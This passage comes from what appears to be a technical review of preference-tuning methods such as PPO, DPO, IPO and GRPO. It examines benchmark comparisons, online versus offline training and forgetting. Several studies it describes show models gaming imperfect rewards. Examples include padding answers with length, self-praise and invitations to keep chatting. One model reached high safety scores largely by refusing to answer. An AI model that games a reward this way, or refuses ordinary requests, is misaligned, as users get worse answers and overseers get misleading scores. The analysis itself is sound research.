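| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |

Ivison and colleagues report that PPO produces safer models than DPO, by 2.3 points on average. Nearly all of that gain comes from data from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote on anonymous models' answers. Its voters seem to have favored more toxic responses, and training on their votes cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO but only to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was very slightly worse on safety. The result is therefore better evidence that PPO was less affected by one bad dataset than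 that it makes models safer in general. PPO may have been less affected simply because it moved the model less far from the SFT model. The study used the same labelled data for both methods but tuned each method's settings separately, so these distances could differ.

PPO's coding advantage is more consistent, appearing on all five datasets. Some of it comes from DPO lowering scores. On Nectar, DPO reduced the coding score from 45.1 to 39.0, while PPO left it nearly unchanged. Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems when the prompt included no examples, which may explain their gains in mathematics.

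PPO needs a reward model and a separate set of training prompts, which DPO doesn't, and these can matter as much as the choice between the two methods. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average score of best-of-16 sampling by 4.2 points but PPO's by only 0.6, though the comparison is rough because the averages cover different sets of tests. Most of PPO's gain came from school mathematics. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training mix lowered the overall average of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 65.8 to 58.9, well below the 64.1 that DPO reached. The same change lowered the average of a 13-billion-parameter model trained with PPO by only 0.4 points.

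#### Changing only the dataset

Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO on 14 datasets. The average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model, and three of the datasets made the model worse. The best was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated responses on separate qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Its advantage seems to come more from the labels than from the text of the responses, since subsets built from the responses of strong, middling and weak models gave similar averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5.

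Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran a similar comparison on newer models. They held the DPO settings fixed and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of five open datasets. The average score over 14 benchmarks differed by 3.8 points between the best and worst datasets for Llama and by 2.5 for Qwen. Scores on single benchmarks varied much more. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a minimum word count, the Llama scores ranged from 69.9 to 80.4.

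The datasets differ in size as well as quality, so these ranges don't isolate the effect of the labels. But Djuhera and colleagues did find a lot of label noise. In four of the five datasets, an independent reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. Some of the disagreement must be the reward model's own error, but OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other at about the same rate.

A dataset's effect also depends on the model being trained. Training on a dataset of only code comparisons lowered the Llama model's score on a science reasoning test from 55.0 to 45.1. With the same data and loss, the Qwen model's score went from 59.2 to 59.6. The choice of model can therefore determine whether a ten-point gap appears on one benchmark, even when the optimizer and data stay the same.

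### Eight methods at four model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the largest recent comparison with full results, with about 240 training runs in a single codebase. The runs used Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The paper compares SFT, four offline preference methods (DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO) and three relatives of GRPO (SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO), but not PPO.

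The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and the main test was 1,319 further GSM8K problems. The study therefore compares ways of training a model to solve arithmetic problems, with no judgments of helpfulness, tone or harm. SFT used the dataset's reference solutions instead of the model's own attempts, so its results also reflect different training data.

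| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SGRPO did best at 1.5 billion parameters, 19.3 points ahead of SimPO. At 7 billion, the order of the offline methods reversed, with SimPO moving from last to first and SFT from first to last. Li attributes the reversal to scale and advises developers to test methods at the model size they plan to deploy.

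#### Does the ranking really reverse?

The table uses strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the required format. Li also reports a flexible score, which accepts the right number in any format. At 7 billion parameters, the flexible scores are 85.0 for DPO, 83.1 for IPO, 82.5 for KTO, 81.0 for SimPO and 80.3 for SFT. SimPO drops from first place to fourth, and the spread halves from 9.4 points to 4.7. Li attributes SimPO's higher strict score to unusually good formatting. Another possibility is that the model kept writing after its answer, so a flexible scorer that takes the last number in a response would pick the wrong one.

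Formatting distorts the 3-billion-parameter results even more. The starting model scores 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring. After training, the flexible scores are 44.3% for SFT, 42.9% for DPO and 40.6% for SimPO. SFT raised the strict score by more than 7 points but lowered the flexible score by about 19. Li's estimate that scale adds about 50 points, by far the largest effect in the study, is also based on strict scores.

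Li also trained the smaller models in full but used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for the 7-billion-parameter model. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, which takes less computing power. Li compared the two methods at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, but scores at that size mostly reflect formatting failures. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about 7 billion parameters, where full training required too much computing power to try.

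The other change is the number of independent runs. Li discovered that a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, had made supposedly different random seeds produce identical training runs. Li fixed this and repeated the runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not at 7 billion, so each score at 7 billion in effect comes from a single run. SimPO leads DPO by 2 points at that size, while two DPO runs at 3 billion that differed only in their seed ended 4 points apart.

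#### The small spread on MATH

Li tested five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and their scores ranged from 26.50% to 27.04%, a spread of 0.54 points. On three tests of general reasoning, the averages differed by at most 0.47 points, and no method changed the starting model's average by more than 0.29 points. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly within the training distribution.

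That fairly describes where the training had an effect, but it doesn't show how the methods would compare if a developer trained them on MATH. All five models were trained only on GSM8K, and if that training doesn't carry over to harder problems, the scores will be nearly equal whichever method was used. With 5,000 problems, the standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, which is larger than the whole spread. Li presents SimPO's rise from last place on GSM8K to second on MATH as another reversal, but it could easily be due to chance.

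#### Twenty versions of DPO

Li's other main experiment compares DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. Vanilla DPO averaged 49.8%, ORPO did best at 53.9%, and SimPO did worst at 38.2%. If the 19 comparisons were independent, the usual 5% threshold would give at least one false alarm about 60% of the time. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by 19, to about 0.0026. ORPO's 4.1-point lead over vanilla DPO had a p-value of 0.013, so it was not significant at this threshold. SimPO's deficit was the only significant difference.

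Li concludes that none of the variants beats DPO and that changes to the loss are worth about one point. The first claim accurately reports the test, but the second doesn't follow, because the test could hardly have detected a modest improvement. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds. With five runs per method and the same variability, a variant would need a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. Li says the design had 80% power to detect differences of one point or more, which is hard to reconcile with a 4-point lead failing to pass that threshold.

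The result also depends on which estimate of DPO's variability is right. In the main comparison, three DPO runs at the same model size had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. With that figure, ORPO's lead would have passed easily. All three IPO runs there also beat all three DPO runs by more than 2 points. The best of 19 variants will usually look better than it is, because luck affects which one comes first, so ORPO's true advantage is probably below 4 points. But the data are compatible with several variants being a few points better than DPO on this task.

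SimPO's poor result may be due more to its settings than to its loss. Li's main configuration set β to 0.1 and the margin to 0.5. With these values, the preferred response meets the margin only when its average log-probability per token is at least 5 nats higher than the rejected one's, which makes each token about 148 times as probable on average. Almost no realistic pair would reach that gap, so the loss keeps training the model to widen the gap on pairs it already ranks correctly. Li used default settings throughout and argues that tuning is unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

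The one-point estimate also leaves out some of the study's own results. SGRPO and GSPO are online methods that differ in whether the loss works token by token or on whole responses. At 1.5 billion parameters, they ended 18 points apart, although GSPO's score comes from an earlier checkpoint. CISPO, a further change to the same loss, broke down and scored 5%. Loss functions can therefore matter when a change makes training unstable. Li's evidence supports only the narrower claim that close relatives of DPO tend to end up within a few points of one another.

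Other work mostly agrees with that narrower claim. Ivison and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which DPO's variants performed similarly, and *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) has the same conclusion in its title. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found standard DPO more stable and effective than the alternatives for personalized writing, where the better response is the one that suits a particular user. In a much bigger benchmark, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms over 3,500 runs, far more repetition than Li could manage. But they used a single model size, as Li points out, so their study can't show whether a ranking holds as models grow.

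### Models that reason before they chat

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used DPO, PPO and GRPO to train models to write out a chain of reasoning, as many newer models do, before responding to everyday requests. All three methods used the same set of about 7,500 prompts and the same reward model. The DPO pairs were responses sampled from the starting model, so this DPO was much closer to PPO than the usual version trained on other models' text.

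The table gives averages over seven tests of chat, creative writing, instruction following and knowledge, for the models that reason first:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | 31.2 | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B after SFT | 33.0 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after SFT | 37.8 | 43.0 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct after SFT | 34.1 | 37.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 |
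| Llama 3.1 8B, no SFT | 1.4 | 4.3 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no SFT | 10.6 | 22.9 | 10.0 | 36.4 |

After SFT, the optimizers rank in the same order every time, and GRPO beats DPO by about 5 points on average, more than the 2.7 points that reasoning added under GRPO. Without SFT, the ranking is less stable. PPO beat DPO by 21 points on Llama but lost to it by 13 on Qwen, where PPO failed to improve the starting model.

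These gaps are larger than the ones Ivison and colleagues found, and the optimizer may not account for all of the difference. Bhaskar and colleagues used one software library for DPO and another for PPO and GRPO, and the learning rates differed in most runs. DPO had a β of 0.1, while PPO and GRPO had a KL weight of 0.001 and a reward whose standard deviation was about 14. That penalty is so weak that both could probably move far from the starting model. DPO's preference pairs also stayed fixed throughout training.

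The reward model mattered more than any of this. When Bhaskar and colleagues used a weaker one with GRPO, the Llama model's average was 30.2 instead of 42.1. That was slightly below its starting score and 6 points below DPO with the better reward model. Changing the prompts lowered scores by 3 to 5 points.

The ranking also reverses on a different kind of test. On WildBench, where an AI judge grades chat responses, the first Llama model in the table rose from −1.6 to 17.3 with DPO, 21.7 with PPO and 38.1 with GRPO. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed explicit instructions, the same model fell from 56.0 to 45.1, 43.4 and 36.4. GRPO scored below DPO on IFEval for all four models that had been through SFT. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas".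 On this explanation, GRPO did worst on IFEval because it was the most effective at optimizing an incomplete reward.

### What benchmark scores reveal about alignment

A divergence between scores on judged and checkable tests is one of the more useful signs of overoptimization in benchmark results, because detecting it doesn't require a gold reward. Ivison and colleagues saw something similar within single PPO runs. With further training, scores on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, kept rising while IFEval and GSM8K scores fell, so a study that reported only AlpacaEval would have counted the extra training as an improvement.

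Benchmarks can also catch obvious damage, such as the lower safety scores after training on Chatbot Arena votes, but they are less good at showing why a score went up. When Xu and colleagues removed every pair with two safe or two unsafe responses from PPO's training data, the model still gave safe responses 94.9% of the time, close to the rate of much more helpful models, but it often did so by refusing to answer. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, training the Llama model only on code comparisons raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 46.8 to 56.2, almost as large a gain as the best general dataset produced. It seems unlikely that comparing programs taught the model to be truthful, and the Qwen model's score barely changed. More likely, the Llama model's score rose because something else changed, such as how the model weighs cautious answers.

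Chat scores can rise while a model picks up habits that few users would ask for. After GRPO, Bhaskar and colleagues' Llama model wrote responses that were about 170 words longer on average. The share of responses ending with an invitation to keep talking rose by 23 percentage points, and the share containing self-praise rose by 22. The AI judges either rewarded these changes or didn't penalize them.

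Most of the scores in these studies barely measure diversity or calibration. Li used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so a model that would give the same solution every time when sampled can get the same score as one that would give fifty different solutions. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence, so it wouldn't show the overconfidence that a small β can cause.

Tests that allow many attempts are an exception. On CodeContest, Xu and colleagues' SFT model solved 0.9% of problems within 10 attempts and 12.0% within 1,000. Untuned PPO solved 4.3% within 10 but only 7.7% within 1,000, as one would expect if training had made the model better at a few kinds of solution and less likely to try the rest. With all three changes to its settings, PPO solved 6.8% within 10 and 21.4% within 1,000, ahead of the SFT model on both. Both runs used PPO, so the apparent loss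 of variety came from the settings.

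## Experiments that change one ingredient at a time

Most comparisons of PPO with DPO change both the loss function and the source of the training responses. A few experiments keep the loss fixed and change only the responses. Even when all the labels derive from the same preference pairs, a model in these experiments usually learns more from responses it has just written than from a fixed dataset, though researchers disagree about why.

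### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained policies with the IPO loss both offline, on pairs from a fixed dataset, and online, on pairs that the current policy generated. The online runs used Calandriello and colleagues' Online IPO.

The set-up follows Gao and colleagues' simulations. A gold model with 11 billion parameters labelled the fixed pairs, and offline policies trained directly on those labels. Online policies trained on labels from a 770-million-parameter proxy, which was itself trained on the same labelled pairs, so their labels were less accurate. The gold model also determined each policy's win rate against a fixed opponent.

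The four datasets covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. On all four, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, in both online and offline training. Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on every dataset. Its advantage was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two.

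Worse tuning probably doesn't explain why offline training did worse. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths offline but only one configuration online, though that configuration came partly from earlier tuning on the summarization task. Distance from the reference model doesn't explain the gap either, because the curves compare policies at equal KL.

### Five tests of the gap

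Online training may work better because it covers a wider variety of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on the saved pairs. Replaying them in the original order reproduces the online run, since every update is the same. When they shuffled the pairs, the new policy trained on the same prompts, responses and labels as the online one, but in most cases it did little better than ordinary offline training. Performance suffered only when the shuffling was heavy.

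This is the cleanest one-factor experiment in preference tuning. It shows that the content of the online data isn't a sufficient explanation, and it rules out the proxy's labels, which both runs shared. It doesn't refute the coverage theory of Song and colleagues, though. The saved pairs cover the responses that the online policy generated during training, but a policy trained on them in a different order can drift towards responses that appear nowhere in the data. Chatbot Arena was a partial exception, because training on the shuffled data there brought the policy much closer to the online result.

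To test whether better responses would help offline training, Tang and colleagues replaced the fixed responses with pairs written by the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. This contradicts the theory of IPO, in which the trained policy should improve on whichever policy wrote the data. But the theory assumes that the data cover every possible response, and the final online policy writes only a narrow range of them.

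A more intuitive reason may be that the loss compares the two responses in a pair only with each other. If both are far better than anything the SFT model writes, the label shows which one is slightly better, but not that either is better than the model's usual output. In a further test, pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from an early online checkpoint worked better than pairs from an early and a late checkpoint, so closeness to the starting model mattered more than the quality of the responses or the contrast between them.

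IPO trains a policy to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, so the third test was whether policies that do this poorly also write poorly. The proxy preference model classified its training pairs with 70% to 90% accuracy, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The online policies wrote the best responses but classified the fixed pairs slightly worse than chance. Among the offline runs, accuracy and win rate were barely related. A more accurate offline policy therefore wouldn't necessarily write better, although the proxy's accuracy could still be part of why online training works.

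The fourth test replaced the loss with plain imitation of the better response in each pair, which amounts to rejection sampling with two samples. Online training still did better than offline training on two of three datasets, but on Chatbot Arena offline training did about as well or slightly better. Surprisingly, training on the shuffled data now did about as well as training online. The order of the data therefore mattered a lot for IPO but hardly at all for imitation. A likely reason is that a good response is worth imitating at any stage of training, whereas a comparison between two responses is most useful while the policy might still write either.

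Finally, Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy. On two of three datasets, the gap between online training and shuffled online data shrank considerably as the policies got larger. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly, and they conclude that scale alone probably won't remove it. However, three sizes are only weak evidence of a trend, and the larger policies trained for fewer steps with smaller batches.

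### DPO against DPO

Swamy and colleagues ran a similar experiment to find out why results in practice don't match their own equivalence theorem. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss in both arms and GPT-4o as the judge. The offline arm trained on human comparisons. For the online arm, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint and adding only one linear layer. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy was trained with DPO on the best and worst.

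Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO across three random seeds. When Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison with progressively smaller fractions of the data, the lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points of win rate. More training doesn't explain the lead, because both methods started from the SFT model and took the same number of steps. A round of online DPO, using a reward model trained on the same preference data, also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO more than a second pass over the human data did.

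"Online" means something weaker here than in the IPO experiments. The policy writes a batch of summaries and then trains on that batch, without writing new ones after every update. Online DPO's pairs were fresher than the human ones, but they also had a much sharper contrast. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 25 samples are about 3.9 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two random samples.

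Another experiment by Swamy and colleagues helps to separate these effects. The human comparisons involved summaries from many different models, whereas this experiment used a narrower dataset of the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. With the same model writing the responses in both arms, offline DPO roughly matched online DPO from the SFT model, even though the online pairs had a sharper contrast. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the offline labels now came from the same model that judged the results. But a further round of online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy and using new summaries from it, still brought an improvement.

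The two studies are consistent on this point. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned their SFT model on both responses in every pair, so their offline data already resembled its output, but online training still performed better. Matching the starting model to the data removes one disadvantage of a fixed dataset, but the mismatch returns as the policy changes.

#### The explanations they reject

Before offering their own explanation, Swamy and colleagues consider five others:

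| Proposed reason for the online advantage | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | The reward model's labels contain no new information about people's preferences |
| Offline methods fail to stay near the reference model | Both arms used the same regularizer, and adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap |
| Extra samples make the optimization easier | Adding prompts, for nearly three times as much online data, barely changed the win rate |
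| Reward models can learn from more varied data than policies can | Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy when all the data came from the SFT model |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses | True in their tests, but this needs an explanation itself |

The reply about varied data is persuasive for summarization. The reply about fresh samples shows that they can't help by adding new information, but a network with limited training might still learn more from the same information when the examples resemble its current output. Adding prompts doesn't test this, because both versions of the online run used fresh responses.

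Swamy and colleagues don't fully reject the last explanation. They compared an ordinary reward model with the implicit rewards of two kinds of policy, one trained with DPO and one trained on the same pairs without a reference model. The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human preferences best, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The ranking was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of many new summaries. They were puzzled that networks of the same size, with the same starting weights and data, differed even on familiar responses.

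### Is judging a summary easier than writing one?

They argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and so takes fewer labels to learn. A reward model scores a finished summary, while a policy has to choose every next word, and to do that well it needs to represent how good all the possible continuations are. Similarly, judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy that produces the route has to know the right direction at every junction.

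Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among samples about as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one did no better. They offer this as evidence that summaries are easy to judge. The result is suggestive, but larger reward models did help in other experiments. Larger proxy reward models steadily reduced overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' simulations, and a larger reward model improved best-of-16 by several points on the benchmarks Ivison and colleagues used.

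The more ambitious evidence comes from two tasks designed to remove the advantage of judging:

- *Two-word summaries.* With so little to write, generating a summary should be about as easy as judging one. A round of online DPO improved the offline policy by about one percentage point at most.
- *Word overlap as the reward.* Swamy and colleagues scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording appears, in the same order, in a human-written reference. A judge needs to know the reference, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a further pass of offline DPO brought a small one.

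The hypothesis predicts both results, but so do rival explanations. A fixed dataset can cover most of the plausible two-word summaries because there are so few of them, so the coverage explanation also predicts that the gap will vanish. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to infer a hidden text from a few comparisons and may be too inaccurate to help. A stronger test would make writing harder while keeping coverage and the reward model's accuracy about the same, and check whether the online advantage grows.

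The summarization experiments therefore give the hypothesis moderate support. It accounts for the results on one task with one family of models, and nothing in the experiments contradicts it, but they don't rule out other explanations. The hypothesis is also compatible with a benefit from fresh samples. Even if the reward model contains information that the policy lacks, training still has to transfer it, and scoring the policy's current responses is an effective way to do that.

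### When old data weaken the penalty

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, blame the explanation that Swamy and colleagues thought they had mostly excluded, which is faulty regularization. Let ρ be the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Near the start of training, when ρ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

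log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The middle term rewards the policy for widening the gap, and the squared term limits the widening. When the current policy generates both responses, as in online DPO, the gradient of the squared term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model, so the squared term acts as a KL penalty.

This no longer holds on old pairs. If both responses in a pair have become a thousand times less likely than they were under the reference model, their log-ratios are equal, so ρ and the penalty are both zero, even though the policy now assigns its probability to entirely different responses. Fresh pairs would include the responses the policy now generates, so the penalty would apply to them.

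Nguyen and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with four possible responses, comparing the direction of the squared term's gradient with that of the true KL gradient. With a large β, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. As β fell and the policy moved further from the reference model, they diverged, and in some cases the squared term pushed the policy even further away.

This weakens one of the replies in the table. Using the same regularizer in both arms doesn't produce the same regularization, because the formula restrains the policy only on the responses it is applied to. The other half of that reply still holds, because Song and colleagues' HyPO, which measures KL on fresh responses, didn't match published PPO results.

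#### Reweighting the old pairs

The proposed remedy is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by

w = [ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] · [ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ]

A pair gets more weight if the current policy has become more likely to write both responses, and less if it has become less likely to. If each response is now half as likely as before, the pair gets a quarter of its original weight. When the reference model wrote the data and can produce everything the policy can, the weighted loss equals the online DPO loss on average, without new sampling.

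These weights can become very large. If the policy makes each token of a 200-token response just 2% more likely, the whole response becomes about 52 times more likely, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 2,700. A few pairs would then dominate training. Nguyen and colleagues cap the weights, which stabilizes training, but the loss then no longer exactly matches the online loss.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and, for summarization, an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. At a β of 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the training data and then got worse. The weighted version levelled off at a KL divergence of about 30 nats and didn't decline. On the HH-RLHF dialogue data, its win rate with GPT-4 as judge was 74.0%, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO.

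These results show that reweighting reduces overoptimization, but not how much of the online advantage it recovers, because the experiments had no online arm. The improvement may also come simply from training less. As the policy became less likely to write the responses in the data, the average weight shrank and training gradually stopped changing the policy, an effect Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping. Reweighting also cannot add responses that are missing from the dataset.

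### Fresh responses and pushing bad ones down

PPO differs from imitation in two ways that are easy to run together. It learns from fresh responses, and it actively lowers the probability of bad ones. DPO does the latter without the former. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, treat these as separate ingredients:

| | Lowers the probability of bad responses | Only imitates good responses |
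|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses | PPO, online DPO | Repeated rejection sampling |
| Fixed responses | DPO, IPO | SFT on the preferred responses |

They compared the methods on language tasks with artificial rewards, which let them control which responses were best. In one task the shortest response was best, so the model had to learn to write text it rarely wrote. In another, the best length was the average length in the dataset, which the model already produced often. A third also favored short responses, but its preference data had a very different length distribution from the model's own responses.

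When the best responses were rare, both ingredients helped. To vary freshness, Tajwar and colleagues changed how many responses PPO collected before updating. With batches of 64, every update used new responses. With batches of 256, split into four updates, the last update used responses from a policy three updates old. Even this short delay slowed learning. With fixed data, DPO did much better than training on the preferred responses with SFT. Online DPO, which has both ingredients, did best, ahead of PPO and offline DPO. When the best length was already common, all the methods performed about equally well.

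The ingredients can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how far the policy has to move. This might be why results on Chatbot Arena differed in the IPO experiments, though nobody has tested that. Tajwar and colleagues expect real preference data to resemble the harder tasks more often, because labelers tend to favor longer responses than the reference model usually writes.

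Tajwar and colleagues confirmed parts of this pattern with less artificial rewards. On AlpacaFarm, a simulation of human feedback, fresher data raised the gold reward for two online methods. On UltraFeedback, offline DPO improved a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model much more than imitation did. The artificial rewards depended only on length, so the exact ranking of online DPO and PPO may not carry over to richer preferences, and they make no general claim that online DPO is better.

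They also found that PPO could make eight updates on the same batch without getting worse, whereas a model trained to imitate the best samples improved with a second update but got worse with too many. They attribute PPO's tolerance to its clipping, which excludes responses from the update once the policy has moved too far from the version that generated them. If they're right, the loss function partly determines how soon fresh data are needed.

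### Does distance predict forgetting?

The same question arises about another side effect, forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while training on a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO with SFT by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then testing it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their earlier ability. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so an explicit penalty can't explain the difference.

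The KL divergence between the original and the tuned model on the new task's prompts predicted forgetting. This is forward KL, averaged over the original model's responses. In the language model experiments, a quadratic curve in KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across both methods.

The figure was 96% in a small image-recognition task, where Shenfeld and colleagues could train many more networks. Given a handwritten digit, a network had to output any digit of the same parity (odd or even), so there were many possible solutions, some much closer to the original network than others. They worked out which perfectly accurate set of labels had the smallest KL divergence from the original network and used it for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning reproduced that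 network's balance of learning and forgetting.

These two interventions are stronger evidence than the correlation. They show that SFT can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning, or less, when it has the right targets. Reinforcement learning seems to find solutions close to the original model because it can only reinforce responses that the model already gives. This is a practical advantage when ideal labels aren't available.

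Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. SFT on correct responses from the starting model still caused substantial forgetting, but SFT caused much less when the model wrote a new set of responses at the start of each pass through the data. Somewhat outdated data therefore seems to provide most of the benefit of fresh data, which is consistent with the IPO experiments, where light shuffling did no harm.

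Both studies compare reinforcement learning with SFT, use automatic checks of correctness as the reward, and measure lost skills instead of reward hacking, so neither directly answers the question about PPO and DPO. A KL divergence that predicts forgetting well could still predict hacking poorly.

### Is "online" part of the optimizer?

"Online" describes how often the developer replaces old responses with new ones from the current policy. The term doesn't describe the loss function, because IPO and DPO can both train on fixed or fresh pairs. Nor does it quite describe the dataset, because a response is fresh only relative to the policy being trained at that moment. When Tang and colleagues trained on the same pairs as the online run but in shuffled order, most of the online advantage disappeared.

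PPO generates fresh responses as part of training. Tang and colleagues chose IPO for their experiments partly because it isn't clear how to run PPO's loss on a fixed dataset. A developer who uses DPO, by contrast, has to decide whether to generate fresh responses.

Whether the optimizer explains the 10-to-12-point lead that Swamy and colleagues measured depends on how "optimizer" is defined. It accounts for the whole lead if online and offline DPO count as different optimizers, but for none of it if an optimizer is a loss function, since both arms used the same loss. The broader definition is more useful for predicting how a model will turn out when a lab says it used PPO, because PPO normally involves generating fresh responses. The narrower definition is better for finding the cause, and it gives a developer with a disappointing DPO model reason to try regenerating the pairs before replacing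 the whole training method.

Even on the narrow definition, the loss has some effect. Shuffling the data removed most of IPO's online advantage but had almost no effect on imitation, and PPO's clipping seems to let it reuse a batch that would produce bad updates in a plainer method. Part of the gap therefore comes from using a loss that needs fresh comparisons on stale data, rather than from the loss or the schedule alone.

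## Tests for specific failures after training

An average over many benchmarks mixes good changes with bad ones, so it is little help in finding the cause of a particular failure. Narrower tests are more useful. If models trained on the same preferences with several different methods all show the same failure, and the failure disappears when researchers change the preferences but keep the method, the method probably isn't the main cause. By that standard, padded answers are the clearest case of a failure caused by the reward.

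### Long answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets, and also tried DPO on each. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions. Stack contains answers from technical forums, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains chat responses that a language model wrote after prompts asking for a good answer or a bad one. Lengths are in tokens:

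| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average length after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from sorting responses into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing PPO's responses with the SFT model's in the same bin. On WebGPT, the two scored about the same at any given length, so almost all of PPO's reward gain came from writing more than twice as much. Stack looks better partly because the SFT model's answers were already near the maximum length, so PPO had little room to lengthen them.

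Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Length alone can't explain the judges' preferences, because the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT was longer than the length-only model's answers but won only 48% of the time. Still, on the usual test of success, PPO did about as well with a reward that contained no information about quality as it did with a learned reward model.

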